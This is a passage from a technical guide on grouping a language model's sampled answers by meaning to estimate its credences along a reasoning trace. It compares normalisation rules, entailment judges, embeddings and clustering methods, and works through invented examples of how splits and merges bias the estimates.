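A good error detector can also be a poor estimator of probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues detected errors best at a temperature of 0.5, which distorts the credences considerably. The safest default for estimating credences is to count the sampled answers in each meaning group. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) also chose counts in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, partly because they avoid problems caused by differences in answer length.

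### When to read, sample or score

Reading the token probabilities directly is best when the options are fixed, their first tokens differ, and little probability falls outside them. It also requires access to those probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Sampling needs only the text of the answers, and it is the better choice when nobody knows the possible answers in advance or when their wording varies a lot.

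A third approach is to sample candidate answers first and score them afterwards, which suits studies that follow the same few answers through many positions. CoVo, an existing method described by Yu and colleagues, samples several complete traces for a question and collects their different final answers. At each step of a trace, it then computes how probable each answer is. CoVo uses length-normalised scores, which are enough to find the closest answer but do not give credences.

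To estimate credences from token probabilities, a researcher can collect all the strings sampled at a few positions, group them by meaning, and compute each string's ordinary probability at every position. Each string should include whatever ends the answer, such as the closing bracket of the box. Otherwise the probability of "Melbourne" would also cover "Melbourne, Victoria", and adding the two would count the longer answer twice.

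It is best not to rescale the sums, because each one is a lower bound on the credence of its meaning. Suppose that at some position the probabilities of the collected strings add up to 0.52 for Melbourne, 0.27 for Canberra and 0.06 for Sydney. The remaining 0.15 belongs to uncollected strings. Melbourne's credence must lie between 0.52 and 0.67, and Canberra's between 0.27 and 0.42, so Melbourne is certainly ahead, whereas counts from a small sample could not establish that.

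These bounds hold however the researcher found the candidates, because each string contributes its own probability. Aichberger and colleagues, for instance, search for alternatives by taking an answer such as "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing a word that is important for its meaning with a reasonably likely alternative, and letting the model complete the sentence. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, ten answers found this way contained 74% more meanings than ten ordinary draws. Counting such answers instead of using their probabilities would badly distort the credences.

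The uncollected probability also shows where the list of candidates is inadequate. Answers collected near the end of a trace may cover 0.95 of the probability there but only 0.40 near the beginning, where the model might still assign high probability to answers that become unlikely later. The bounds are then too wide to be useful, and the researcher should sample new forced answers at the early positions.

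## How are answers with the same meaning grouped?

Counting forced answers gives good credence estimates only if each answer is put in the right cluster. A few fixed rules are often enough to group numbers and short names. Longer answers need a model that compares them in pairs, and the researcher must then decide how to form clusters from the results.

### Normalisation

Once software has extracted the answer from the sampled text, normalisation rules rewrite it in a standard form. Each rule can also cause mistakes:

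| Rule | Answers it brings together | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore letter case | "MELBOURNE" and "Melbourne" | Treats the variables N and n as the same |
| Remove articles and punctuation | "the Netherlands" and "Netherlands." | Deletes the answer "A" to a question about blood groups |
| Standardise numbers | 64, 64.0 and 64.00 | Reads "1,500" as 1500 where the writer meant 1.5 |
| Convert units | "5 km" and "5000 m" | Treats 5 km and 5 m as equal, if the rule simply deletes the units |
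| Replace aliases | "UK" and "United Kingdom" | Assigns "Congo" to the wrong one of two countries |
| Test symbolic equality | n(n + 1)/2 and n²/2 + n/2 | Treats √(x²) and x as equal, although x may be negative |

A computer algebra program such as SymPy tests symbolic equality by subtracting one expression from the other and checking whether the difference simplifies to zero. Some studies use simpler rules. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), the rules for MATH count three ways of typesetting the fraction one half as the same answer, but count 0.5 as a different answer. The paper acknowledges that such strict rules may mislabel equivalent answers.

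Normalisation works well for numbers, option letters, dates and short names. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same string. Two answers are grouped together exactly when their standard forms are identical, so if one answer matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third. This is not guaranteed if a rule also accepts numbers that are close to each other.

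Rules are less useful when the model adds words to its answer. In the invented sample of twenty forced answers about Australia's seat of government, ignoring case and removing articles raises the share of "Melbourne" only from 0.35 to 0.40. The rules leave "Melbourne, Victoria", "city of Melbourne" and "Melbourne, not Canberra" as separate answers. Another rule could search each answer for a city name, but it would find two cities in "Melbourne, not Canberra".

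### Rules compared with models

Most evidence on rule-based and model-based checkers comes from grading, where a checker compares a model's answer with a known correct one. Grouping requires the same kind of comparison between two sampled answers. A checker that misses a match would split answers with the same meaning into separate groups, and one that accepts a false match would merge answers with different meanings.

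*General-Reasoner* (2025), a project that trains models to reason across many subjects, compared a rule-based checker with a model trained for checking on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The rule-based checker agreed with Gemini on 22.2% of them, and the trained model agreed on 78.7%. The rules failed most often on lists and free text. They also rejected some multiple-choice answers because they gave the option's text instead of its letter. The comparison covers only answers that Gemini accepted, so it does not show how often either checker would accept a wrong answer.

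Rule-based checkers work much better in mathematics than in general science. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of tools that grade models' answers, they accept on average 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics, compared with 35–58% in general science. At least 99% of the answers they accept in mathematics are correct.

Even in mathematics, rule-based checkers can reject a correct answer because of small differences in format. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a problem whose answer is two lists of four numbers. A model gave both lists correctly but in the opposite order and in two separate boxes. Two of three rule-based checkers rejected the answer, while OpenAI's o3 model accepted it.

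Rules rarely accept a false match but often miss a true one, so it makes sense to apply them first and use a model only for the pairs they reject. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) uses SymPy to compare answers to research-level problems, then has a language model re-examine those that SymPy marked wrong. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) also uses a model only where the rules find a mismatch or an ambiguity.

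This arrangement can repair mistaken splits but not mistaken merges, because the model isn't given the pairs that the rules accepted. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. A rule like that would put 10,000 and 10,001 in one cluster, and the model could not separate them. The rules in the first stage should therefore be strict.

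### Bidirectional entailment

For answers in ordinary language, the standard method is the one that Kuhn and colleagues introduced and Farquhar and colleagues later used with other judges. It goes through the sampled answers one at a time:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own and make it the representative of that cluster.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the representative of the first cluster. Test whether the representative implies the new answer, and then whether the new answer implies the representative.
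3. If both tests succeed, add the new answer to that cluster. Otherwise, compare it with the representative of the next cluster.
4. If no representative matches, put the new answer in a new cluster and make it the representative.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every answer is in a cluster.

The pseudocode that Kuhn and colleagues published has no instruction to stop after a match. Read literally, it would also give every matched answer a new cluster of its own. Farquhar and colleagues make clear that only an answer without a match should start a new cluster.

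For the two tests, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to compare pairs of texts. They put the question in front of each answer and joined the two texts with a separator. The model then labelled the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. A test succeeded only if the label was entailment.

The table applies the method to five strings from the Australian example, with the verdicts that a good judge should give.

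| New answer | Representative | Does the representative imply the new answer? | Does the new answer imply the representative? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne" | None yet | – | – | Opens cluster 1 |
| "Canberra" | "Melbourne" | No | No | Opens cluster 2 |
| "the city of Melbourne" | "Melbourne" | Yes | Yes | Joins cluster 1 |
| "Melbourne, not Canberra" | "Melbourne" | Yes | Yes | Joins cluster 1 |
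| "Sydney" | "Melbourne" | No | No | Goes on to cluster 2 |
| "Sydney" | "Canberra" | No | No | Opens cluster 3 |

The fourth string shows why the judge needs the question. "Melbourne" alone doesn't rule out Canberra, but here it does because the question asks for a single city, so the two answers are equivalent.

Testing whether each answer implies the other keeps vague answers apart from precise ones. If the model had also answered "a city in Victoria", then "Melbourne" would imply that answer. But that answer would not imply "Melbourne", because the city could be Geelong, so the two would go in separate clusters.

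Identical strings don't need a judge to compare them, so it is enough to group the distinct strings and add up the counts within each group. The five strings in the table account for fourteen of the twenty forced answers.

### Greedy grouping and connected components

This procedure is greedy: it puts each answer in the first cluster that matches and never moves it. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, use a variant to look for models that give unusually uniform answers on sensitive topics. For each answer that doesn't yet have a cluster, the variant starts a new one and adds all later unassigned answers that match that answer. This produces the same clusters as the procedure above if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

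Comparing each new answer with only one member of a cluster is safe if equivalence is transitive, meaning that A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C. A judge's verdicts may not be transitive, even though true sameness of meaning is. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. They report that this caused no noticeable problem in practice.

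The main alternative uses connected components. The researcher tests every pair of answers and links those that match. Answers connected by a chain of links form one cluster. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, linking two answers if the judge's probability of entailment exceeds a fixed threshold in both directions.

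The difference matters when an answer is vague. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the question of when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Their method put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different clusters, which made the model look uncertain although the distinction probably didn't matter. A more lenient judge would match these two answers, but it might also match "1998" with "1 November 1998" while still recognising that the two full dates conflict.

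Suppose that ten forced answers contain "1 October 1998" four times, "1998" twice and "1 November 1998" four times. These counts are invented. With the lenient judge, the result depends on the grouping method and, for greedy grouping, on which answer comes first:

| Method | Clusters | Credences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, "1 October 1998" first | October with "1998"; November alone | 0.6 and 0.4 |
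| Greedy, "1 November 1998" first | November with "1998"; October alone | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Greedy, "1998" first | All three together | 1.0 |
| Connected components, any order | All three together | 1.0 |

The credence in October can therefore be 0.6 or 0.4, or October can end up in the same cluster as November. If the ten answers arrive in random order, "1998" comes first one time in five. When it does, greedy grouping gives a credence of 1, although the model's credence is split between two dates.

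Connected components don't depend on the order of the answers, but a single vague answer can join two large clusters that contradict each other. Longer chains of matches can join answers that have even less in common. Greedy grouping limits this because every member of a cluster must match the same representative.

*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested how much such chains matter in an audit of models that answer questions about images. The audit flags a model when its answers are unusually uniform and differ from those of other models. It flagged 142 cases with connected components and 138 with a stricter rule for mutual entailment. Nine of the ten most suspicious cases stayed the same. Chains thus mainly affected borderline cases. However, the test only compared which cases the audit flags, and a credence can be far off at one position even if that overall result hardly changes.

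In the BSkyB example, it is best to keep "1998" in its own cluster, with a credence of 0.2. The credence in 1 October is then between 0.4, if neither vague answer meant that date, and 0.6, if both did. In general, a researcher can test all pairs within each cluster and inspect any cluster in which two members do not match. If the researcher uses greedy grouping, starting with the most frequent strings makes the order repeatable and usually gives each cluster a typical representative.

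### Prompted language models

A general-purpose language model can replace the small entailment model. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first semantically entails the second. The model had to reply with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". They chose GPT-3.5 for their main experiments because its classifications agreed well with those of human raters.

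Min and colleagues used almost the same prompt with GPT-4o-mini. Their pseudocode accepts any reply that contains the word "entailment", including "no entailment". It is safer to accept only replies that exactly match one of the permitted labels.

Another approach is to ask a model directly whether two answers are equivalent. The prompt can then define what counts as the same answer. For science problems, the prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) allows equivalent algebraic expressions, alternative names for a compound, different units and small rounding differences, such as 6.69 for 6.7. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) prompts the judge to check the algebra and ignore the order of elements in a set, unless the question requires an ordered list.

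Allowing small numerical differences can create the same chains as a vague date. If the judge accepts differences of up to 0.05, then 6.60 matches 6.64 and 6.64 matches 6.68, but 6.60 does not match 6.68. Rounding every number to a fixed precision before grouping avoids this, but it separates some close numbers that fall on either side of a rounding boundary.

A researcher must adapt grading prompts before using them for grouping. The judge in *Beyond Scalars* receives the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and labels the response correct or incorrect. Grouping by this label would put Canberra and Sydney together, because both are wrong. For grouping, the judge must compare the two sampled answers with each other, whether or not either is correct. One GPT-4o prompt in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of answer checkers in mathematics, includes the instruction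 that the model does not need to answer the question itself. This instruction is also useful in grouping, since a judge that solves the problem may start to grade the answers.

The model under study can also serve as the judge. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* uses this approach, with the same sampling settings as for generating answers, and describes this as a limitation. A model that confuses two concepts when it answers may confuse them again when it judges. With random sampling, the judge may also give different verdicts on the same pair. Min and colleagues store each verdict and reuse it for repeated comparisons, which makes the verdicts consistent but not necessarily right.

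### Sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in a space with many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cosine similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two vectors, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher can treat two answers as equivalent if their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

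Datta and colleagues used this method for forced answers in the task where the model had to write a search query. They treated two queries as the same answer if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Embeddings suit this task because queries with slightly different meanings are interchangeable if they would retrieve the same documents. They used similarity as a substitute for running the searches. In their other tasks, they could compare option letters, single tokens or tool names directly.

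They drew one query at each position and counted a switch whenever the similarity between consecutive queries fell below the threshold. This rule can miss a gradual change. If each query's direction differs from the previous one by 20 degrees, consecutive queries have a similarity of 0.94 and count as the same. After two such steps, the similarity to the original query can be as low as 0.77, yet the rule would have recorded no switch. Comparing every query with a fixed set of representatives would reveal the change.

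Similarity is a riskier test for short factual answers. "Melbourne" and "Sydney" are both large Australian cities, and "Melbourne, not Canberra" has the same words as "Canberra, not Melbourne". An embedding model may place the answers in each pair close together even though they are incompatible. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model and its input text, so 0.9 is not a general standard.

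In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate method for short answers. They put the question in front of each answer, convert the text to lower case, remove articles and standardise characters that computers can store in several ways, then compute an embedding of the whole text. A clustering algorithm called K-medoids picks a few of the answers as cluster centres and assigns every other answer to the nearest centre. To choose the number of clusters, the software tries several values and favours clusters that are compact and far apart.

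Researchers can read each cluster's centre because it is a real answer. However, the procedure allows a single cluster only if all the embeddings are practically identical. If a model always answered Melbourne but used two different wordings, the procedure would look for at least two clusters. Raveendran and colleagues tuned their settings to predict which answers were wrong, and the best settings for that purpose may not group answers correctly.

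### Graded similarity

All the methods so far give a yes or no for each pair of answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to measure uncertainty in language models, points out that a judge can also return a graded score. "10 cents" and "$0.10" would score close to 1, while a vague date and a precise one might get an intermediate score. This avoids an arbitrary yes or no for borderline pairs.

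Kernel methods, which Raveendran and colleagues discuss as an alternative to clustering, use such scores directly. They arrange the similarities between all pairs of answers in a square table, or matrix, and calculate an entropy from its eigenvalues. These are numbers that describe how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. After scaling the matrix so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1, the entropy is

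H = −Σ λ × ln λ, summed over all eigenvalues.

If every similarity is either 0 or 1 and the answers form clear clusters, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the share of answers in each cluster. The result then equals the ordinary semantic entropy computed from counts. With intermediate similarities, the eigenvalues no longer correspond to particular answers.

If two forced answers have a similarity of 0.5, the scaled matrix has 0.5 in both diagonal cells and 0.25 in the other two, and its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.56 nats, between 0 for identical answers and 0.69 for unrelated ones, which is a reasonable measure of how much the answers differ. But the eigenvalue 0.75 corresponds to an equal mixture of both answers, so it is not the credence in either. A kernel method can therefore show that a model is uncertain at some position, but not how much probability it gives to Melbourne.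 To estimate that probability, the researcher still has to decide which answers count as Melbourne.

### The same clusters at every position

Semantic entropy at a single position depends only on the sizes of the clusters, so the clusters do not need names. But to follow a credence through a trace, a researcher must match the clusters at one position to those at the next. If software groups the answers at each position separately, cluster 1 may be Melbourne at one position and Canberra at another.

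Matching the clusters afterwards solves only part of the problem, because greedy grouping may pick a different representative at each position, and a judge that samples its replies may change its verdict. The same string could then join the main Melbourne cluster at one position and form its own at the next, which would look like a change in the model's credences.

The solution is to pool the answers from all positions and group them once:

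1. Normalise the forced answers from every position, and list each distinct string with its count at each position.
2. Group the strings in this list, ignoring where they came from.
3. At each position, add up the counts of the strings in each cluster and divide by the number of forced answers there.

This is the usual plug-in estimate, but with clusters that all positions share.

Putting answers with the same meaning in separate clusters can make the estimated credence too low, as the Australian sample shows. At the original position, twelve of the twenty answers mean Melbourne, including two that read "Melbourne, Victoria". Suppose that at a later position sixteen of twenty mean Melbourne, including eight that read "Melbourne, Victoria". The correct estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The table shows the credence in the main Melbourne cluster if the judge sometimes fails to match the longer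 wording.

| Grouping | Original position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, with a split only at the later position | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Pooled, without a split | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Pooled, with a split | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Separate grouping would make Melbourne appear to lose a third of its credence just as the model becomes more confident in it. Pooling doesn't prevent the split, as the last row shows, but it makes the same mistake at every position. A researcher who spots "Melbourne, Victoria" in the list of clusters can therefore correct the whole trace with one merge into "Melbourne".

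Liao and colleagues use pooled grouping to compare models. For each image-question pair, they collect ten responses from each of six models, pool all sixty and group them by meaning, then calculate the share of each model's responses in each cluster. The same calculation works for a trace if positions replace models.

By contrast, Hu and colleagues sample twelve answers without the text retrieved by a search and twelve with it, and group each set separately. They want to reward a model for searches that make the correct answer more probable, so they find the cluster in each set that matches the known correct answer and compare its probability before and after the search. This is enough to follow the correct answer, but it would not show whether the probability came from Canberra or from Sydney, and it does not work when the correct answer is unknown.

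Pooling works only if a string means the same thing at every position. "Melbourne" does, but "the second option" or "the same city as before" may refer to different answers depending on the trace. Before pooling, the researcher should replace such phrases with the answers they refer to, or give them separate clusters where the reference is unclear. Refusals and empty outputs also need clusters that stay the same throughout the trace.

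A larger pool also contains more vague answers that could link incompatible clusters. An answer such as "a city in Victoria" may appear only near the start of a trace, but with connected components and a lenient judge, it could merge Melbourne and Geelong at every position. Checking all pairs within each cluster is therefore especially important after pooling. If the researcher later adds positions, comparing the new strings with the existing representatives leaves the old clusters and the credences computed from them unchanged.

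## How often does grouping go wrong, and which way does it push the credences?

Splits make a model seem less certain than it is, and merges make it seem more certain. Drawing more forced answers does not correct these errors, because the judge tends to make the same mistakes on the new ones.

### Splits and merges in the Australian example

In the invented sample of twenty forced answers, twelve mean Melbourne, six mean Canberra and two mean Sydney. Seven of the twelve are just the word "Melbourne", and the other five are worded differently, such as "Melbourne, Victoria". If a judge puts these five in a separate cluster, the main Melbourne cluster has a credence of 0.35 instead of 0.60.

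The table shows this mistake and three others. Where the Melbourne answers are split across clusters, the table gives the credence of the largest one. The last column gives the share of the 190 pairs of answers that the grouping handles correctly, by joining two answers with the same meaning or separating two with different meanings.

| Grouping | Melbourne | Canberra | Entropy (nats) | Correct pairs |
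|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Melbourne split 7/5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.31 | 82% |
| Melbourne split 4/4/4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.56 | 75% |
| Sydney merged with Canberra | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 94% |
| "Melbourne, Victoria" split off and Sydney merged with Canberra | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 83% |

When Melbourne's 12 answers are split into three clusters of four, Canberra appears to be the favourite with only six answers. The credences for Canberra and Sydney are still correct, because splitting the answers for one meaning doesn't change the other meanings' shares of the total.

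Splitting a cluster with credence p raises the entropy by p times the entropy of the division. For a cluster with credence 0.60, a 7/5 division has an entropy of 0.68 nats, so the increase is 0.60 × 0.68, or 0.41 nats. Merging clusters lowers the entropy by the same formula, so mistakes in large clusters change the entropy most.

In the last row, the effects of a split and a merge on the entropy nearly cancel, leaving it almost right at 0.94 nats. But Melbourne's lead over Canberra has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.10, so a plausible entropy is no evidence that the clusters are correct.

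Both kinds of error fit into one formula:

estimated credence(c) = (1 − s) × correct share(c) + m.

Here s is the fraction of answers meaning c that fall outside c's main cluster, and m is the fraction of all answers that are put in that cluster by mistake. For the 7/5 split, s is 5/12 and m is 0, which gives 0.35. Canberra overtakes Melbourne once s exceeds one half.

### Agreement with human grouping

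McCabe and colleagues compared several grouping methods with the judgements of one human annotator. GPT-4o-mini answered each of 131 questions 100 times. Each question, such as "Name a continent on Earth", had more than one correct short answer. The annotator sorted the answers by meaning, and the researchers measured how often each method agreed with the annotator about whether two answers belonged in the same group.

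| Method | Answers had several meanings | Answers had one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional entailment, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Bidirectional entailment, small entailment model without the question | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Embeddings, hierarchical clustering | 0.69 | 0.60 |

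When all the answers to a question have the same meaning, the only possible grouping error is to split them. GPT-4o-mini wrongly separated 20% of the pairs of answers to such questions, and the small entailment model separated 11%. If every question had the same error rate and the answers fell into two clusters, the main cluster would contain about 89% of the answers with GPT-4o-mini and 94% with the entailment model, when it should contain all of them. Some questions probably had much higher error rates, and others had no errors.

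When the answers have several meanings, the agreement rate does not show which way grouping errors move the credences. In the Australian example, splitting the Melbourne answers into groups of 8 and 4 leaves 83% of pairs correct and lowers Melbourne's credence to 0.40. Merging Melbourne with Sydney leaves 87% correct and raises it to 0.70. So the credences can have sizeable errors in either direction even when agreement is 0.84 or 0.85.

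The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Pairwise agreement rises when a method keeps different answers apart, which is easy when there are many meanings. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is based only on pairs that the method or the annotator joined. On this index, embeddings with a limit of 0.075 scored 0.87 on questions with several meanings, while both entailment methods scored 0.84.

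These figures are rough, because there was only one annotator and GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers. In the one-meaning column, agreement also fell from 0.80 to 0.76 at the widest distance limit, even though a wider limit should join more answers and so reduce splits.

McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that missed matches may raise entropy. Small samples tend to lower it, so the two errors can offset each other, but they are not necessarily equal.

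### Why matching answers end up apart

Added detail is a common cause of splits. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives two examples of answer pairs that fail the entailment test. In the first pair, mitochondria produce energy for the cells in one answer and provide energy to cells in the body in the other. In the second, both answers describe mammals as warm-blooded animals with hair, but one adds humans and dogs as examples.

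Strictly speaking, the test is often right to reject such pairs, because a short answer doesn't imply the extra claims in a longer one. But those claims may be irrelevant to the question. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, describe an extreme case. They asked a model for the capital of Australia, and several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented history or statistics. The normalised entropy (the entropy divided by its largest possible value) reached 1.0, which means that every answer had its own cluster. With ten answers, each would have a credence of 0.10, although nearly all of them named the same city.

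Pishehvar and colleagues solved this by extracting a short final answer from each sample and grouping only those answers. A forcing prompt that ends in an open answer box has much the same effect because it leaves little room for extra claims.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured several of these problems separately. They built four sets of answer pairs, each designed to expose one weakness, and calculated the average score an existing tool gave each set. They also tested a sentence encoder (a network that computes embeddings) they had retrained for this purpose. Scores in the table should be high for the first two sets and low for the other two.

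| Pairs | Number | Existing tool | Its average score | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answer | 1,000 | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare name, both correct | 1,000 | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Correct sentence and a copy with the key fact changed | 1,000 | General sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Correct and wrong answer with the same last four words | 491 | Internal activity of the answering model | 0.87 | 0.35 |

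The first set paired the shortest and longest correct answers among twenty samples. One example pairs "Charles Darwin" with a sentence that also gives the year he published his book, so this set tests unequal length and added detail together. The second set matters for forced answers because a model may complete the same forcing prompt with a bare name in one draw and a full sentence in another. Entailment models learn mostly from complete sentences, which may explain why they handle bare names badly.

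The averages are not error rates, because an average of 0.29 could mean that most pairs scored about 0.3 or that nearly a third scored close to 1. Hoche and colleagues chose difficult pairs on purpose, so the entailment model should do better on ordinary ones.

The way a researcher presents the question to the entailment model can also cause splits. Pishehvar and colleagues first put each answer in a template of the form "Question: ... Answer: ..." to clarify short answers. This lowered the entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers, probably because the model's training data contained little text in this format. Removing the template solved the problem.

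However, some answers match only as replies to the question, so removing it altogether would miss those matches. A possible compromise is to combine the question and answer into a normal sentence, such as "Australia's seat of government from 1901 to 1927 was Melbourne", but this still needs testing on the entailment model in use. A simple test is to compare each answer with an exact copy of itself and with a trivially reworded version. If the model fails to match these pairs, the format is at fault.

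### Why different answers end up together

Shared wording is the main cause of merges. In Hoche and colleagues' third set, for example, two sentences about *The Origin of Species* differ only in whether they name Charles Darwin or Alfred Wallace as its author. A general sentence encoder gives pairs like this an average similarity of 0.91.

This weakens Grewal and colleagues' case for embeddings. Their three examples of equivalent answers, including the two about mitochondria and mammals, have similarities between 0.89 and 0.97. On average, the contradictory pairs from Hoche and colleagues fall in the same range. The studies used different encoders, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a threshold low enough to group the equivalent answers together would also group many contradictory ones.

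The fourth set shows a similar problem with a model's internal activity at the last token of an answer. "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film" end with the same words, and those words affect the last token's representation more than the name at the start does.

Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder on groups of three answers to the same question: two correct ones, a and b, and a wrong one, w. Each input included the question. The training minimised

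loss = max(0, similarity(a, w) − similarity(a, b) + 0.2).

The loss is zero once the two correct answers are more similar to each other than to the wrong one by at least 0.2. All three answer the same question, so the encoder cannot separate them by topic and has to rely on the factual difference. When the researchers took the wrong answers from other questions instead, the encoder was less useful for detecting errors.

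The retrained encoder is better on all four sets, but its clusters may still be inaccurate. Hoche and colleagues join two answers if their similarity exceeds 0.5. Similarity averages 0.57 for a sentence and a matching bare name, and 0.45 for two contradictory sentences. These averages are so close to the threshold that many pairs may be grouped wrongly. The test pairs also came from the same process as the training data, though from different questions.

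The encoder was also neither trained nor tested on separating two different wrong answers. Every training group contained two correct answers and one wrong one, and all four test sets compared a correct answer with something else. Hoche and colleagues show that the encoder correctly groups two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France, but not that it separates Madrid from Rome. In the Australian example, Canberra and Sydney are both wrong, and the estimated credences depend on separating them.

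### Hedged and partial answers

A forced answer may be hedged, as in "probably Melbourne". It should be grouped with "Melbourne", because the method measures how strongly the model favours an answer by how often that answer appears. A strict entailment test may separate the two, since "probably Melbourne" does not imply that Melbourne is correct. This would lower Melbourne's estimated credence merely because of the wording.

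"Melbourne or Canberra" is different because it does not choose between the cities. A judge may group it with whichever city's cluster it is compared to first. If two of twenty answers are like this, the judge's choice of cluster moves 0.10 of the probability from one city to the other. It is better to give such answers their own cluster and report the range of possible credences, as with the vague dates in the previous section.

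Partial answers, such as "a city in Victoria", need similar care. Asking for a more specific answer in the forcing prompt would reduce such replies but also change the distribution that the method estimates.

### Choosing the level of detail

Sometimes the correct grouping depends on what the researcher decides the question is about. For example, "1986" and "January 1986" give the same year, so separating them is an error if the question is about the year, but not if it is about the month.

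Suppose we ask a model when a bridge opened, and its twenty forced answers are "1986" eight times, "January 1986" seven times, "March 1986" three times and "1987" twice.

| Level of detail | Credences | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1986: 0.90; 1987: 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Month | January 1986: 0.35; March 1986: 0.15; 1986, no month: 0.40; 1987, no month: 0.10 | 1.25 |

The model is confident about the year and much less confident about the month, so both rows are right. Reporting only one entropy without stating its level of detail would be misleading.

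The question often determines what level of detail matters when grouping answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" should count as one answer because the question doesn't ask for the play's title. When the question is ambiguous, the researcher should choose a level of detail before looking at the credences and include it in the judge's instructions. Otherwise the judge may choose a different level for each pair of answers.

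### False changes of mind along a trace

A constant error does limited harm to a study of how credences change. If the judge always separates a quarter of the Melbourne answers from the rest, the estimates for Melbourne are all a quarter too low, but they still rise and fall at the right positions. An error that changes along the trace causes more trouble.

Suppose that Melbourne's credence is 0.60 at two positions and that the judge always groups the plain word "Melbourne" separately from longer forms of the same answer. At the first position, seven of the twelve Melbourne answers are the plain word. At the second, the model answers more briefly, and eleven of the twelve are the plain word. This change in wording alone raises the estimate from 0.35 to 0.55 and lowers the entropy from 1.31 to 1.07 nats, which makes the model look more confident than it did at the first position.

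Answers can also become more exact, for instance after the model recalls a date in full. Here are invented counts for the bridge at an early and a late position:

| Answer | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| "1986" | 16 | 4 |
| "January 1986" | 2 | 14 |
| "1987" | 2 | 2 |

If the question is about the year, the credence in 1986 is 0.90 at both positions. But if the judge puts "1986" and "January 1986" in separate groups, "1986" falls from 0.80 at the first position to 0.20 at the second, while "January 1986" rises from 0.10 to 0.70. The model seems to have changed its answer, although it has only added the month.

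Pooling the answers from all positions does not prevent this, because the mix of strings still changes.

Grouping different answers together can hide a real change in the model's credences. If Canberra and Sydney share a cluster, and the model moves from 0.30 for Sydney and 0.10 for Canberra to 0.10 for Sydney and 0.30 for Canberra, the cluster's estimate stays at 0.40.

Before treating a jump in credence as a change in the model's answer, a researcher can list the strings that gained and lost the most answers between the two positions. If "1986" lost twelve and "January 1986" gained twelve, only the wording changed, and the grouping put the two wordings in different clusters. Plotting the average answer length along the trace also helps, since a sudden change in length often means a change in wording. Grouping can also hide a real change by putting different answers in the same cluster,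 so the researcher has to check the strings inside each large cluster, even where its credence is flat.

### When better grouping changes little

More elaborate grouping does not always improve results. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) tested eight open models on six question sets. Two of these, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, had short free-text answers, which Chejarla first grouped by simple normalisation and exact matching. Chejarla then repeated the analysis with a small entailment model that could also group answers with different wording.

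The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The entailment model lowered the AUROC on the two sets by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the method. Across all six sets, it changed no comparison between methods by more than 0.4 points.

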